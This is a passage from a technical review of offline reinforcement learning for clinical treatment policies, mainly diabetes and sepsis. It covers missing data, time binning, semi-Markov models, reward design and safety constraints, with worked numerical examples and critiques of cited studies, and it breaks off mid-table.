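Some facts are recorded for some patients but not others, or for one patient in March but not in June, whereas a hidden reason for treatment is missing from every patient's record. In a diabetes clinic, an HbA1c value is usually missing because the patient did not come or because nobody ordered the test. Both can depend on how the patient is doing, so the gap is an example of *informative missingness*. The timing of visits is also informative, but many studies discard it before learning begins.

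### Why a value is missing

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms of missing data. Let $Y$ be the patient's HbA1c on a given day, measured or not, let $X$ be the rest of the record, and let $O = 1$ if the laboratory reports a value.

| Mechanism | Chance of a reported value | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | $P(O=1)$, the same for everyone | A courier loses a batch of blood samples |
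| Missing at random | $P(O=1 \mid X)$, which depends only on recorded facts | Doctors order more tests for patients whose last HbA1c was high |
| Missing not at random | $P(O=1 \mid X, Y)$, which depends on the unseen value as well | Patients whose glucose has risen stay away, and nothing else in the record explains it |

Suppose 1,000 patients are due for an HbA1c test. Half take their tablets regularly and average 7%, and the other half do not and average 9%, so the average for all 1,000 is 8%. If 90% of the first group attend but only 50% of the second, the average among those tested is 7.7%. If the analyst has pharmacy records showing who collects their tablets, the missing values are missing at random, and weighting each attending patient by 1/0.9 or 1/0.5 recovers the 8%. Without those records, the same values are missing not at random, and the analyst has nothing to base the weights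 on. The HbA1c column is identical in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell from it why values are missing.

### Filling the gaps

Most learning algorithms need a number in every column. The simplest way to fill a gap is to carry the last value forward, which assumes that nothing has changed since. For example, a hypothetical patient has an HbA1c of 7.4% in January. By April it has risen to 8.8%, but nobody tests it. The doctor adds a drug that month because the patient's home meter shows high readings, and by July the HbA1c is 7.9%. With January's value carried forward, the drug appears to have raised HbA1c by 0.5 percentage points, although HbA1c actually fell by 0.9 points after the drug was added.

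Carrying values forward is easier to defend for the state than for the reward. The doctor in April also had only January's laboratory result, so that value and its age fairly describe the laboratory information available at the time. A carried-forward reward, however, is an outcome that nobody observed. A straight line between the January and July values would put April at 7.65%, but this estimate uses the July result, which a policy in use in April would not have.

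*Multiple imputation* predicts each missing value from the rest of the record, adds random variation to reflect the uncertainty, and repeats this to produce $m$ completed datasets. The analyst estimates the policy's value in each one and averages the results. The variance of that average is

$$\bar W + \left(1 + \frac{1}{m}\right) B$$

where $\bar W$ is the average squared standard error within the datasets and $B$ is the variance between their estimates. If five datasets give values of 5.9, 6.2, 6.4, 6.6 and 6.9, each with a standard error of 0.3, then $B$ is 0.145 and the combined standard error is 0.51. A single completed dataset would have concealed the extra uncertainty. In its usual form, the method assumes that values are missing at random and that the prediction model is right. In the attendance example without pharmacy records, it would predict the absent patients' values from those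 who came and return 7.7% again.

A *missingness indicator* is an extra column that shows whether a value is present. It lets a program learn that untested patients do worse, or that doctors treat them differently. Using it assumes that a missing test will mean the same thing once the policy is in use. If a clinic starts posting test kits to people who miss appointments, the patients who remain untested will differ from the untested patients in the old records. The policy can also cause such a change by altering how often doctors order tests.

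Recurrent neural networks read the visits in order and update a running summary of the patient at each one. The input can include the indicators and the time since each measurement, so the network can learn how much weight to give an old value. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained such a network to reproduce a patient's current measurements and predict the next ones, then assumed that its summary contained everything relevant about the past. This is a strong assumption, because a network trained to predict blood pressure may drop a detail that matters for choosing treatment but hardly affects the next reading. The network also learns the testing habits of the hospital that supplied the records, so it has the same weakness as the indicators.

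Another option is to build a model that seldom needs the missing values. Matsson (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making*, illustrates this with a made-up check-up programme in which everyone over 65 takes a cognitive test and mainly those with low scores get a brain scan. A standard decision tree for predicting cognitive impairment used the scan result first, although most patients had no scan. A tree trained to avoid missing values never relied on a missing value, and its area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 instead of 0.74. This will not always work so well, but it is easy to try, and a doctor can use the resulting rule with the information at hand.

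### Patients who stop coming

When a patient drops out, everything after the last visit is missing. Q-learning and FQE usually use only the reward as the target for a patient's last visit, which assumes that nothing good or bad happened later.

Scoring patients only up to their last recorded visit can, depending on the reward, favour treatments that drive them away. The Singapore registry study's reward is −1 for an HbA1c above target and +4 at a last visit without complications, with a discount factor of 0.9. Under this reward, a patient without complications who is above target at three visits and then drops out of the records scores 0.53, while one who is above target at twelve visits scores −5.92. The first patient's score would be the same if they had a heart attack in another country a month later. Linking the records to hospital and death registers would remove part of this error.

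*Censoring weights* correct for dropout in the same way that importance sampling corrects for treatment choice. Each patient who remains after visit $t$ also stands in for similar patients who left:

$$W^{C}_{t} = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \frac{1}{P(\text{patient returns after visit } k \mid H_k, A_k)}$$

Suppose 1,000 patients start a new drug and 400 of them phone the clinic about nausea. Six months later, 25% of those 400 and 70% of the other 600 are on target, so the true success rate is 52%. Only half of the patients with nausea return, compared with 90% of the rest. Of the 740 who return, 428 (58%) are on target. Weighting each returning patient by the inverse of their group's return rate, which is 2 for patients with nausea and 1.11 for the others, restores the rate of 52%.

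These weights multiply over visits, as treatment weights do. A patient who had a 50% chance of leaving after each of five visits but stayed for all of them would count as 32 patients. In importance sampling, the analyst multiplies this number by the treatment weight, so the effective sample size falls further.

Censoring weights also require a record of the factors that account for who leaves. If nobody logs the phone calls about nausea, the estimate stays at 58%. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) describes a method that allows the chance of dropout to depend on unobserved outcomes. It needs a *shadow variable*, a recorded measurement that is related to the outcome but is not otherwise related to whether the patient leaves. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, object that finding one may require extra measurements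 or expert knowledge.

It is better to count death as an outcome in the reward than to treat it as missing data. Weighting the survivors to stand in for patients who died would estimate the HbA1c those patients would have had if they had lived.

### When bad outcomes go unreported

Wei and colleagues study a related problem in which the patient stays in care but the reward is sometimes missing. Their example is a quality-of-life questionnaire that patients with worsening symptoms tend not to complete, while the clinic continues to record test results and visits. Their method uses the patient's next state as the shadow variable, so it needs no extra measurement. It estimates a *bridge function* $b$, which depends on the state $s$, the treatment $a$ and the next state $s'$. Among patients with the same reward $r$, its average over the next states has to equal that reward:

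$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid r, s, a)\; b(s, a, s') = r$$

Suppose quality of life is good (1) for 500 patients and poor (0) for another 500. The questionnaire is returned by 80% of the first group and 40% of the second. The average on the returned forms is 0.67, although the true average is 0.5. Filling in the missing scores with predictions based on the returned forms leaves the average at 0.67.

The next blood test is normal for 80% of patients with good quality of life and 30% of those with poor quality of life, and the analyst can learn both percentages from the returned forms. The bridge function must be 1.4 for a normal test and −0.6 for an abnormal one, so that it averages 1 for patients with good quality of life (0.8 × 1.4 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1) and 0 for those with poor quality of life (0.3 × 1.4 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0). Of the 400 patients who returned no form, 170 have a normal test and 230 an abnormal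 one, so their imputed scores add up to 100. Adding the 400 points from the returned forms gives the correct total of 500 for 1,000 patients. No single patient can have a score of 1.4 or −0.6, but FQE needs only the averages of the imputed scores.

The next state must be closely related to the reward. If the test were normal for 55% and 45% of the two groups, the bridge values would be 5.5 and −4.5, and chance differences in a few test results would shift the estimate a lot. Among patients with the same reward, state and treatment, the next state must also be unrelated to whether the form came back. If patients who do not return forms also skip their tablets, and this lowers their chance of a normal test by 10 percentage points, the estimate falls to 0.42. Researchers cannot tell from the records whether this is happening.

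Wei and colleagues tested the method on the first ten four-hour steps of 13,943 sepsis patients' records. The reward was the fall in SOFA score. No rewards were missing, so the team deleted some, more often when the patient was getting worse. The table compares each estimate of a policy's value with an FQE estimate from the complete data.

| Rewards deleted | FQE on complete data | Bridge function | Inverse-probability weights | Missing rewards ignored | Regression imputation |
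|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The bridge function had the smallest error every time, and imputing the rewards by regression was worse than ignoring the missing ones. But with 80% of rewards deleted, the bridge function's estimate was more than twice the reference value, so Wei and colleagues overstate its accuracy when they describe it as close to the reference even under severe missingness. The standard errors of the table's estimates were at most 0.06, too small to indicate errors this large. The test also favoured the method, because the artificial deletions satisfied its assumption about the next state.

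Imputation errors can also build up over a long series of decisions. In the team's simulations with 512 patients and about 20% of rewards missing, the mean squared error of regression imputation exceeded 100 million at 32 decisions. The bridge method's error stayed below about 1 for up to 16 decisions. The gap depends on the kind of outcome. When the reward was a simple linear function of the patient's state, regression imputation did much better, and with 80% of rewards missing it came close to the bridge method.

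The main difficulty for diabetes is that the next HbA1c is often both the reward and part of the next state, so a missed visit removes both. The bridge method suits questionnaires and symptom diaries, but it cannot replace censoring weights for patients who stop attending.

### How binning can put a cause after its effect

Intensive-care researchers usually handle irregular timing by *binning*, or cutting the record into equal intervals and summarising each one. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies of offline reinforcement learning published between 2016 and 2026 and found that 43 resampled their data to regular intervals. A bin can contain several measurements and several treatments, so the analyst has to decide which measurements make up the state for each treatment.

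Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood glucose at 7 mmol/L at 6:00 and 14 mmol/L at 8:05, raises the insulin rate at 8:20, and measures 8 mmol/L at 10:00. An analyst groups these records into four-hour bins, from 4:00 to 8:00 and from 8:00 to 12:00. If the analyst takes the state and the treatment from the same bin, the state is 11, the average of 14 and 8. But the reading of 8 came after the insulin increase and partly because of it. This error is called *look-ahead bias*, and a policy trained this way depends on readings it won't have when it makes a recommendation. Frost and colleagues cite *Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which covers this error in sepsis.

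The recommended correction is to take the state from the bin before the treatment, as Sun and Tang do. In the example, the state is then 7, the action is more insulin and the next state is 11. This introduces another alignment error, because the high reading that prompted the insulin is now treated as a result of it, so insulin seems to raise blood glucose.

Frost and colleagues measured how often a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fall in the same time bin, using the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found 39,342 cases in which staff raised the insulin rate after a reading above 10 mmol/L, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which staff lowered or stopped it after a reading below 3.9 mmol/L, with a median delay of 8 minutes. Even with one-hour bins, the reading and the response fell in the same bin in more than 70% of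 these pairs. If the state is taken from the previous bin, the reading in each such pair is treated as coming after the response.

The share is so high because the delay is short compared with the bin width. If the bin boundaries fall at random, two events separated by a delay $d$ land in the same bin of width $w$ with probability $1 - d/w$. For a delay of 14 minutes, that is 77% with one-hour bins and 94% with four-hour bins. Binning therefore reverses cause and effect more often when staff respond faster.

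Averaging the glucose readings in a time bin can also hide hypoglycaemia, since readings of 3 and 9 mmol/L average to a normal 6. Frost and colleagues found that binning concealed many low and high readings and often merged separate insulin adjustments into one.

### A simulated trial of binned data

Frost and colleagues then tested whether these distortions make policies worse, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies. They divided 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing. A moderately skilled reinforcement learning program took the place of clinicians and adjusted insulin at random intervals of ten minutes to two hours. The team prepared the resulting records in four ways: unprocessed, interpolated to a decision every ten minutes, binned at two hours, and binned at four hours. They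 trained policies on each version with behaviour cloning, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, using 50 training runs per combination, and then ran the policies on the test patients.

Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the program that had produced the data when they were trained on unprocessed records. Performance was worse with interpolated records, worse still with two-hour bins, and worst with four-hour bins. Every policy trained on four-hour bins did worse than the original program, and performance was as much as 60% lower than with unprocessed records. When policies were trained by behaviour cloning on binned records, nearly all of their simulated episodes ended early because glucose became dangerously low or high.

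FQE did not reveal the problem, because it evaluated the policies on records with the same distortions as those they had learned from. Its estimates were reasonably accurate on unprocessed and interpolated records, but on binned records they were 1.5 to 3 times as high as the returns the policies achieved in the simulator. A team with only binned records could therefore take a policy worse than current care into a clinical trial, believing it to be much better.

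The interpolated records preserved the order of events but turned one two-hour infusion into twelve ten-minute decisions. A policy trained on them chooses doses as if it could correct them ten minutes later, which is dangerous if the next chance comes two hours later. These policies gave disappointing results even when they could act every ten minutes, so Frost and colleagues suggest that more decisions also create more chances for small errors to lead to unfamiliar states.

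The trial does not show how much of the loss came from reversed cause and effect. In the test, policies made a decision either every ten minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours. A policy trained on four-hour bins therefore never made decisions at the interval it was trained on, which probably explains some of its poor performance. The simulated intervals were also unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas real staff return sooner to a patient who worries them. Frost and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that their simulator may be unusually sensitive to binning because it has few measurements.

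### Are shorter steps safer?

Sun and Tang compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 intensive-care stays for sepsis, with the same patients and procedure for each. They learned policies with batch-constrained Q-learning and evaluated each one on records divided into steps of all four sizes. To test a four-hour policy on hourly records, for example, they repeated its recommendation for four steps. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is an estimated survival percentage. The clinicians' value was 94.09.

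These are the results on hourly test records for the more stable of their two versions, which estimated the clinician policy from similar patients:

| Step used for learning | Weighted importance sampling (95% interval) | Effective sample size | FQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.82 (93.47 to 97.90) | 48 | 94.38 |
| 2 hours | 96.26 (94.12 to 97.98) | 47 | 96.87 |
| 4 hours | 97.58 (94.03 to 99.39) | 26 | 94.11 |
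| 8 hours | 93.33 (91.60 to 96.42) | 50 | 93.38 |

Sun and Tang conclude that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable performance overall, but the evidence for this is thin. The uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, and the four-hour policy has the highest value by importance sampling, though with about half the effective sample size of the others. On four-hour records, the FQE estimates for all four policies were identical. Some of the published FQE intervals do not contain their own estimates, including the interval for the eight-hour policy in the table, which runs from 92.57 to 92.79.

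Sun and Tang's results do show that shorter steps make a policy harder to evaluate. An 80-hour record contains ten decisions with eight-hour steps and 80 with one-hour steps, and importance sampling multiplies together one ratio per decision. On the validation data, the effective sample size reached more than 350 with eight-hour steps but only about 80 with one-hour steps. Longer steps lose more detail about what happened, however, and effective sample size does not measure that loss. To use the same patients for every step length, they also had to exclude anyone whose record was too short for a single eight-hour step, which may have removed some patients who died or recovered quickly.

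### Letting the interval vary

A *semi-Markov* model keeps the actual time between decisions. The Markov decision process behind ordinary Q-learning gives the probability of the next state. A semi-Markov process gives the joint probability of the next state and the time until the next decision, $P(s', \Delta t \mid s, a)$. The reward covers everything that happens in the interval, and the discount depends on its length:

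$$r_k = \sum_{i=0}^{\Delta t_k - 1} \gamma^{\,i}\, p_{t_k+i+1}, \qquad y_k = r_k + \gamma^{\,\Delta t_k} \max_{a'} Q(s_{k+1}, a')$$

Here $p$ is the reward for one unit of time, such as a month, and $y_k$ is the target for the Q-value. FQE needs the same change, but its target uses the Q-value of the action the policy chooses instead of the maximum Q-value.

Discounting per visit ignores the time between visits. Suppose one patient returns after three months and another after twelve, and the next state is worth 5 points to each. With a discount factor of 0.9 per visit, that state counts as 4.5 points for both patients. With a factor of 0.9 per three months, it counts as 4.5 for the first patient and 3.28 for the second.

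Rewarding each visit creates a larger distortion. If a patient earns 1 point for each visit at which they are on target, a patient seen every month can collect 12 points a year, while an equally healthy patient seen once a year collects 1. A drug that requires close monitoring would look better because patients on it come more often. A semi-Markov reward counts months on target instead of visits.

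The change is easy to make in most software. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (Fatemi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) formally describes how to apply it to nearly any offline method that learns values. Frost and colleagues used it in their simulated trial, where the policies trained on unprocessed records did best. Of the 50 studies in their review, only the warfarin study by Petch and colleagues explicitly modelled irregular decision times. Three others treated irregular visits as equally spaced, including the Hong Kong study behind Duramax and the coronary artery study by Ghasemi and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues' state includes the days since the last visit, which helps a policy account for how old its information is but does not correct the discount or the reward.

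### From hours to months

The figures from insulin infusions do not apply to clinic visits months apart, because glucose on an infusion can change within minutes and Frost and colleagues' simulated episodes lasted at most 48 hours. The mechanism is the same, though, because it depends on the delay between measurement and treatment relative to the width of the bin. If a patient has blood taken a week before the appointment at which the doctor changes the prescription, the two events fall in the same three-month bin 92% of the time. An analyst who takes the state from the previous quarter would then record the high HbA1c as a result of the new drug.

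Outpatient records rarely need time bins, because each visit is a natural decision point. The state can consist of whatever the doctor could see then. Constructing it requires the date the laboratory reported each result as well as the date of the blood sample, since a result that arrived two days after the visit cannot have influenced the prescription.

Unlike bedside glucose, HbA1c reflects the previous two or three months, so a test four weeks after a new drug is started still partly measures the old treatment. Patients called back early will therefore seem to benefit less from the same drug than patients seen after six months. A semi-Markov model alone does not solve this, because the state also needs to include how long the patient has been on each drug. The simulator had a reading every ten minutes, but nobody measures HbA1c in the months between visits, so the analyst has to assume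 how it changed when defining the reward.

Chronic care also differs in how often doctors change treatment. Matsson modelled clinicians' choices in sepsis and in rheumatoid arthritis, where patients tend to stay on the same drug from visit to visit. One version first predicted whether the treatment would change and then which treatment would follow, with a separate model for the first prescription. In arthritis, this raised the area under the ROC curve from 92.0% for a single decision tree to 94.9%, and halved the calibration error. In sepsis it made no useful difference. For diabetes, where doctors usually leave the prescription unchanged, the two-step model is a sensible way to estimate the treatment probabilities used in importance sampling.

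The date of the next visit is partly a treatment decision. A doctor who is worried about a patient may ask them to return in four weeks instead of six months, and the closer follow-up may itself improve the outcome. If the action includes only the drug, the drug's estimated effect will include the effect of the follow-up. Adding the planned return date to the action would separate the two effects, if the clinic records the date the doctor asked for as well as the date the patient came. But it would also divide the same patients among more possible actions, leaving fewer records for each.

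## Does the policy pursue the right goal, and can it be kept within safe limits?

Complete records and accurate estimates do not help if the program maximises the wrong measure of benefit. For a patient with diabetes, benefit includes a longer life, fewer complications, fewer episodes of hypoglycaemia and less treatment to put up with. The record has no single measure that combines these, so designers have to decide what to count and how much weight to give each item.

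### How rewards depart from patient benefit

HbA1c is a surrogate, a marker that stands in for the outcomes patients care about, and a treatment can improve it while doing harm. In 2008, researchers stopped intensive glucose lowering early in ACCORD, a large trial in type 2 diabetes, because more patients had died on it than on standard treatment, even though it lowered HbA1c more. A program that maximised HbA1c control alone would have chosen the intensive treatment.

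Basing the reward only on complications and death avoids that error, but these events are rare and late. A patient may make forty visits before a heart attack, and the total reward does not show which of the forty decisions contributed to the heart attack. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, add that a robust patient may survive poor intensive care while a very ill one dies despite good care. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for intermediate improvements, and must decide how much these count relative to the final outcome. For example, *Reinforcement Learning for Intraoperative Hypotension Management with Consideration to Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury* (2026) gives +15 if a patient has no kidney injury within three days of surgery, −15 otherwise, and −1.75 for each step with low blood pressure. Avoiding one injury is then worth about as much as avoiding 17 low-pressure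 steps.

The weight a reward gives to hypoglycaemia relative to HbA1c control can determine which drug a patient gets. Suppose a group of similar patients on metformin needs a second drug. With a sulfonylurea, 70% reach their HbA1c target by the next visit and 10% have a hypoglycaemic episode. With an SGLT2 inhibitor, 60% reach the target and 1% have an episode. If the reward is +1 on target and −1 off target, minus a penalty $p$ for an episode, the average reward is $0.4 - 0.10p$ for the sulfonylurea and $0.2 - 0.01p$ for the SGLT2 inhibitor.

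| Penalty for hypoglycaemia | Sulfonylurea | SGLT2 inhibitor | Recommended drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | Sulfonylurea |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.18 | Sulfonylurea |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.17 | SGLT2 inhibitor |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.15 | SGLT2 inhibitor |

Sun and colleagues, in Singapore, used a penalty of 2 for each episode of hypoglycemia, which makes one episode exactly as bad as one missed target. At that penalty the sulfonylurea is the better choice, because for every hundred patients it gets ten more to target and causes nine more episodes. The recommendation changes at a penalty of about 2.2, so anyone who thinks an episode is 25% worse than a missed target would choose the other drug. That is a value judgment, and no further data could prove them wrong. The penalty is also the same for every patient, although an 80-year-old who lives alone may fear an episode more than a 45-year-old does.

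Discounting can also reverse a recommendation. Suppose one drug prevents kidney failure ten years later in 5% of patients, and the designers value each prevented case at 50 points, for an average of 2.5 points per patient. Another drug gains 0.2 points at the next visit. With four visits a year and a discount factor of 0.9 per visit, the kidney benefit is worth only 0.04 points today, so the program recommends the second drug. With a factor of 0.99, the benefit is worth 1.7 points and the program recommends the first.

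Results from real records are just as sensitive to the choice of reward. In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment with deep reinforcement learning* (2023), policies learned with different rewards had estimated mortalities from 11.3% to 17.2%, compared with 14.5% for clinicians, so the choice of reward alone determined whether reinforcement learning appeared to lower or raise mortality.

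### OVISS and the timing of vasopressin

Septic shock is a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Doctors first give norepinephrine, which narrows the blood vessels, and may then add vasopressin, but guidelines do not specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule for this decision from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The rule determined every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

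The Bottom Line's *OVISS* (2025), a review for intensive-care doctors, lists the points that made up the reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| Low blood pressure recovers to 65 mm Hg over the next four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

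In the external data, 87% of patients would have started vasopressin under the rule, compared with 31% under clinicians. They would also have started at a lower norepinephrine dose (a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 under clinicians) and slightly sooner. Weighted importance sampling estimated the rule's value to be 31 points higher than the clinicians' (95% interval 15 to 52). When clinicians' decisions matched the rule, patients had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91), consistently across the three external databases.

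The external validation is unusually broad, but the mortality result comes from a concordance analysis. Among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians also gave it, only 14% received it in the hour the rule recommended. With an E-value of 1.46, a fairly weak unmeasured factor could explain the association with mortality, and the data did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it.

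The 31-point gain is also hard to interpret. About 41% of the external patients died, so preventing every death would recover only about 8 points from the penalty for dying. Unless the published score uses a different scale, most of the gain must come from hours survived and surrogate measures.

Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, make the related criticism that small surrogate rewards can add up over many hours and outweigh the penalty for death. The Bottom Line gives an example. If the score counts only survival and death, a patient who leaves intensive care alive after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies after 44 hours. With the study's discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who dies scores slightly more, 22.8 against 21.4.

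The review also objects that rewards based on future hours count the same improvement more than once. If a patient's SOFA score falls and stays down, each of the six hourly checks before the fall is followed six hours later by a lower score. The program therefore receives 3 points six times, and those 18 points nearly offset the penalty for a death.

When Kalimouttou and colleagues tested other settings, the mortality result did not hold up well. It was no longer statistically significant with equal weights for all parts of the reward, or with two-hour steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). Murray and colleagues note that equal weights make death count for even less. The most useful addition would be a test they suggest, in which surrogate rewards can never exceed the penalty for death.

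Their criticism of the discount factor is less convincing. They argue that all the values tested, from 0.90 to 0.99, put heavy weight on the long term, and ask for tests at 0.5 to 0.7. But with hourly steps, a factor of 0.90 gives a horizon of only about ten hours, and the penalty for a death two days away shrinks from 20 points to 0.13. A factor of 0.7 shortens the horizon to about three hours. Testing it could show whether the policy pursues quick changes in blood pressure, but would show almost nothing about survival.

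The reward also leaves out side effects. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) reports that atrial fibrillation developed in 47% of patients who received vasopressin earlier than the hospital's protocol allowed, compared with 13% of those whose doctors withheld it when the protocol called for it. This subgroup had only 57 patients and doctors chose who got the drug, so the comparison is weak evidence of harm. But if the harm is real, OVISS's program was not trained to avoid it.

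A randomised trial offers a more direct test of early vasopressin. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, hospitals start the drug when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06217562* lists Intermountain Health as running the trial. In October 2026, Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported that Intermountain researchers had found no survival benefit from giving a septic shock drug earlier, which is probably the VASSPR result. The trial does not test OVISS's rule directly, because that rule weighs several measurements. But the rule is not very selective, since it gives vasopressin to 87% of patients, so if the report does describe VASSPR, the result makes the rule's apparent benefit less plausible.

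### Learning the reward from notes and language models

Some researchers have tried to avoid setting the weights by hand. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, had a language model read discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 (a rapid, possibly avoidable death) to 5 (a good recovery). On 150 summaries, its scores agreed with those of three clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another (weighted kappa of 0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect). The team then trained a reward model on pairs of patients so that the one with the better score would tend to have the higher total reward $R$. In its basic form, the model gives the probability that patient $i$ did better than patient $j$ as

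$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

The researchers used the same algorithm to train one policy with this reward and others with standard rewards, all on data from 25,370 intensive-care stays. Patients whose treatment was closer to the new policy had more days without organ support and recovered from shock sooner, and these associations were weaker for the other policies. The association with mortality was about the same for all the policies. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients in Amsterdam.

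The organ-support result may be partly circular. The policy recommends minimal treatment for less ill patients and uses vasopressors selectively, so patients who received a lot of vasopressor tend to have been treated very differently from what it recommends. Vasopressors count as organ support, so these patients also have fewer days without organ support by definition. Tan and colleagues compared their policy with random doses, but a policy of no drugs would have been a better check. Discharge summaries also describe how patients fared without showing which treatments helped, and they record doctors' judgements rather than patients' priorities.

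Xu and colleagues had a language model write the reward as computer code, in a system called medR. With $\Phi$ for a health score based on the patient's measurements, $C$ for the intensity of treatment and $\lambda$ for its price, the reward is

$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(S_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(S_t, t) - \lambda\, C(A_t)$$

The aim is to prevent *reward hacking*, in which a program earns points in a way its designers did not intend. If each stable hour earned a point, for example, a program could score well by keeping patients stable without getting them better. medR rewards changes in health instead. Over a whole stay, the health terms cancel except for the first and last:

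$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t = \gamma^{T}\Phi(S_{T+1}, T+1) - \Phi(S_1, 1) - \lambda \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1} C(A_t)$$

No treatment can change the starting score, so only the final score and the penalty for treatment matter. The code also shrinks the health score over time to discourage long stays. If the score has shrunk almost to zero by the end, the best policy under this objective is to treat as little as possible, regardless of the patient's outcome.

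On sepsis records, the best medR policy scored −12.4 by weighted importance sampling, compared with −45.3 for a policy trained on survival alone and −54.5 for clinicians. But Xu and colleagues calculated these scores with a reward from another language model, DeepSeek-R1. The result therefore shows that the policy fits the definition of good care in that reward, but it doesn't show that more patients would survive.

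### Forbidding an action or penalising it

Whatever the reward, designers can restrict what the policy may recommend. The simplest restriction is a list of forbidden actions. With $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ for the treatments that the safety rules allow in state $s$, the policy becomes

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

If a rule forbids metformin in kidney failure, the program removes it from the options, however high its Q-value. The program must also exclude metformin when it takes the maximum Q-value for the training targets, or it will calculate the value of today's treatment as if the forbidden drug were allowed at the next visit. This guarantees that the program will never recommend metformin to a patient whose *recorded* kidney function is below the threshold, but it may still recommend the drug to a patient with kidney failure if the test result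 is old or missing.

Giving metformin in kidney failure a reward of −100 is much less reliable than prohibiting it outright. The program has to learn the penalty from the records, and if doctors never prescribed metformin to such patients, no record contains it. The neural network may then recommend the drug anyway. Even if the network learns the penalty, it will still recommend metformin when the estimated benefit is larger. One very large penalty can also distort training. An error of 10% on −100 adds as much to the squared error as a hundred errors of one point, so the network may fit the rare penalty at the expense of ordinary decisions.

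Penalties are still necessary for bad outcomes, because a designer can block a prescription but can't directly rule out an outcome such as hypoglycaemia. They also suit treatments that are usually unwise but occasionally right, because a strict ban would harm the patients who need them.

*Constrained optimisation* sets a limit on harm instead of a price. The program looks for the policy with the highest value among those whose expected harm stays below a chosen level:

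$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{expected harm}(\pi) \le c$$

In the example with two drugs, suppose the limit is five episodes of hypoglycaemia per 100 patients and the reward counts only HbA1c. The best policy then gives the sulfonylurea to 44% of patients and the SGLT2 inhibitor to the rest, which brings 64% of all patients to target. This corresponds to a penalty of 2.2 points, but a doctor can discuss a 5% limit with patients more easily. However, the limit holds only on average, and patients on the sulfonylurea still face a 10% risk. If the estimated risks are too low, the policy will exceed the limit. Xu and colleagues describe their treatment cost as part of a constrained problem, but they state no limit, so it works as another penalty.

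### Staying close to usual care

Another approach limits how far the policy may depart from what doctors already do. Batch-constrained Q-learning excludes treatments that doctors rarely chose for similar patients, whereas conservative Q-learning (CQL) only lowers their estimated values. A designer can also allow at most one dose change per visit. This limits the damage from a single bad recommendation, but a policy that raises the dose at every visit will still reach the maximum.

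*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) altered a learned policy so that it would disrupt clinical practice less. Its method, PROP-RL, recommended each day whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid through the kidneys, to hospital patients who had needed oxygen. The team trained the policy on 29,765 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and tested it on 6,805 later ones. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, and the program sorted patients into 60 states.

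In 36 states, the estimated outcome hardly depended on the treatment, so the policy deferred to the clinicians. In 22 others, it recommended what most clinicians did. It differed from what most clinicians did in only two states, where it always recommended a diuretic and clinicians gave one about a third of the time. The policy's action differed from the clinicians' on about 7% of patient-days, and half of those were in these two states.

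| Test patients | Mortality under clinicians | Estimated mortality under policy | Reduction in percentage points (95% interval) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
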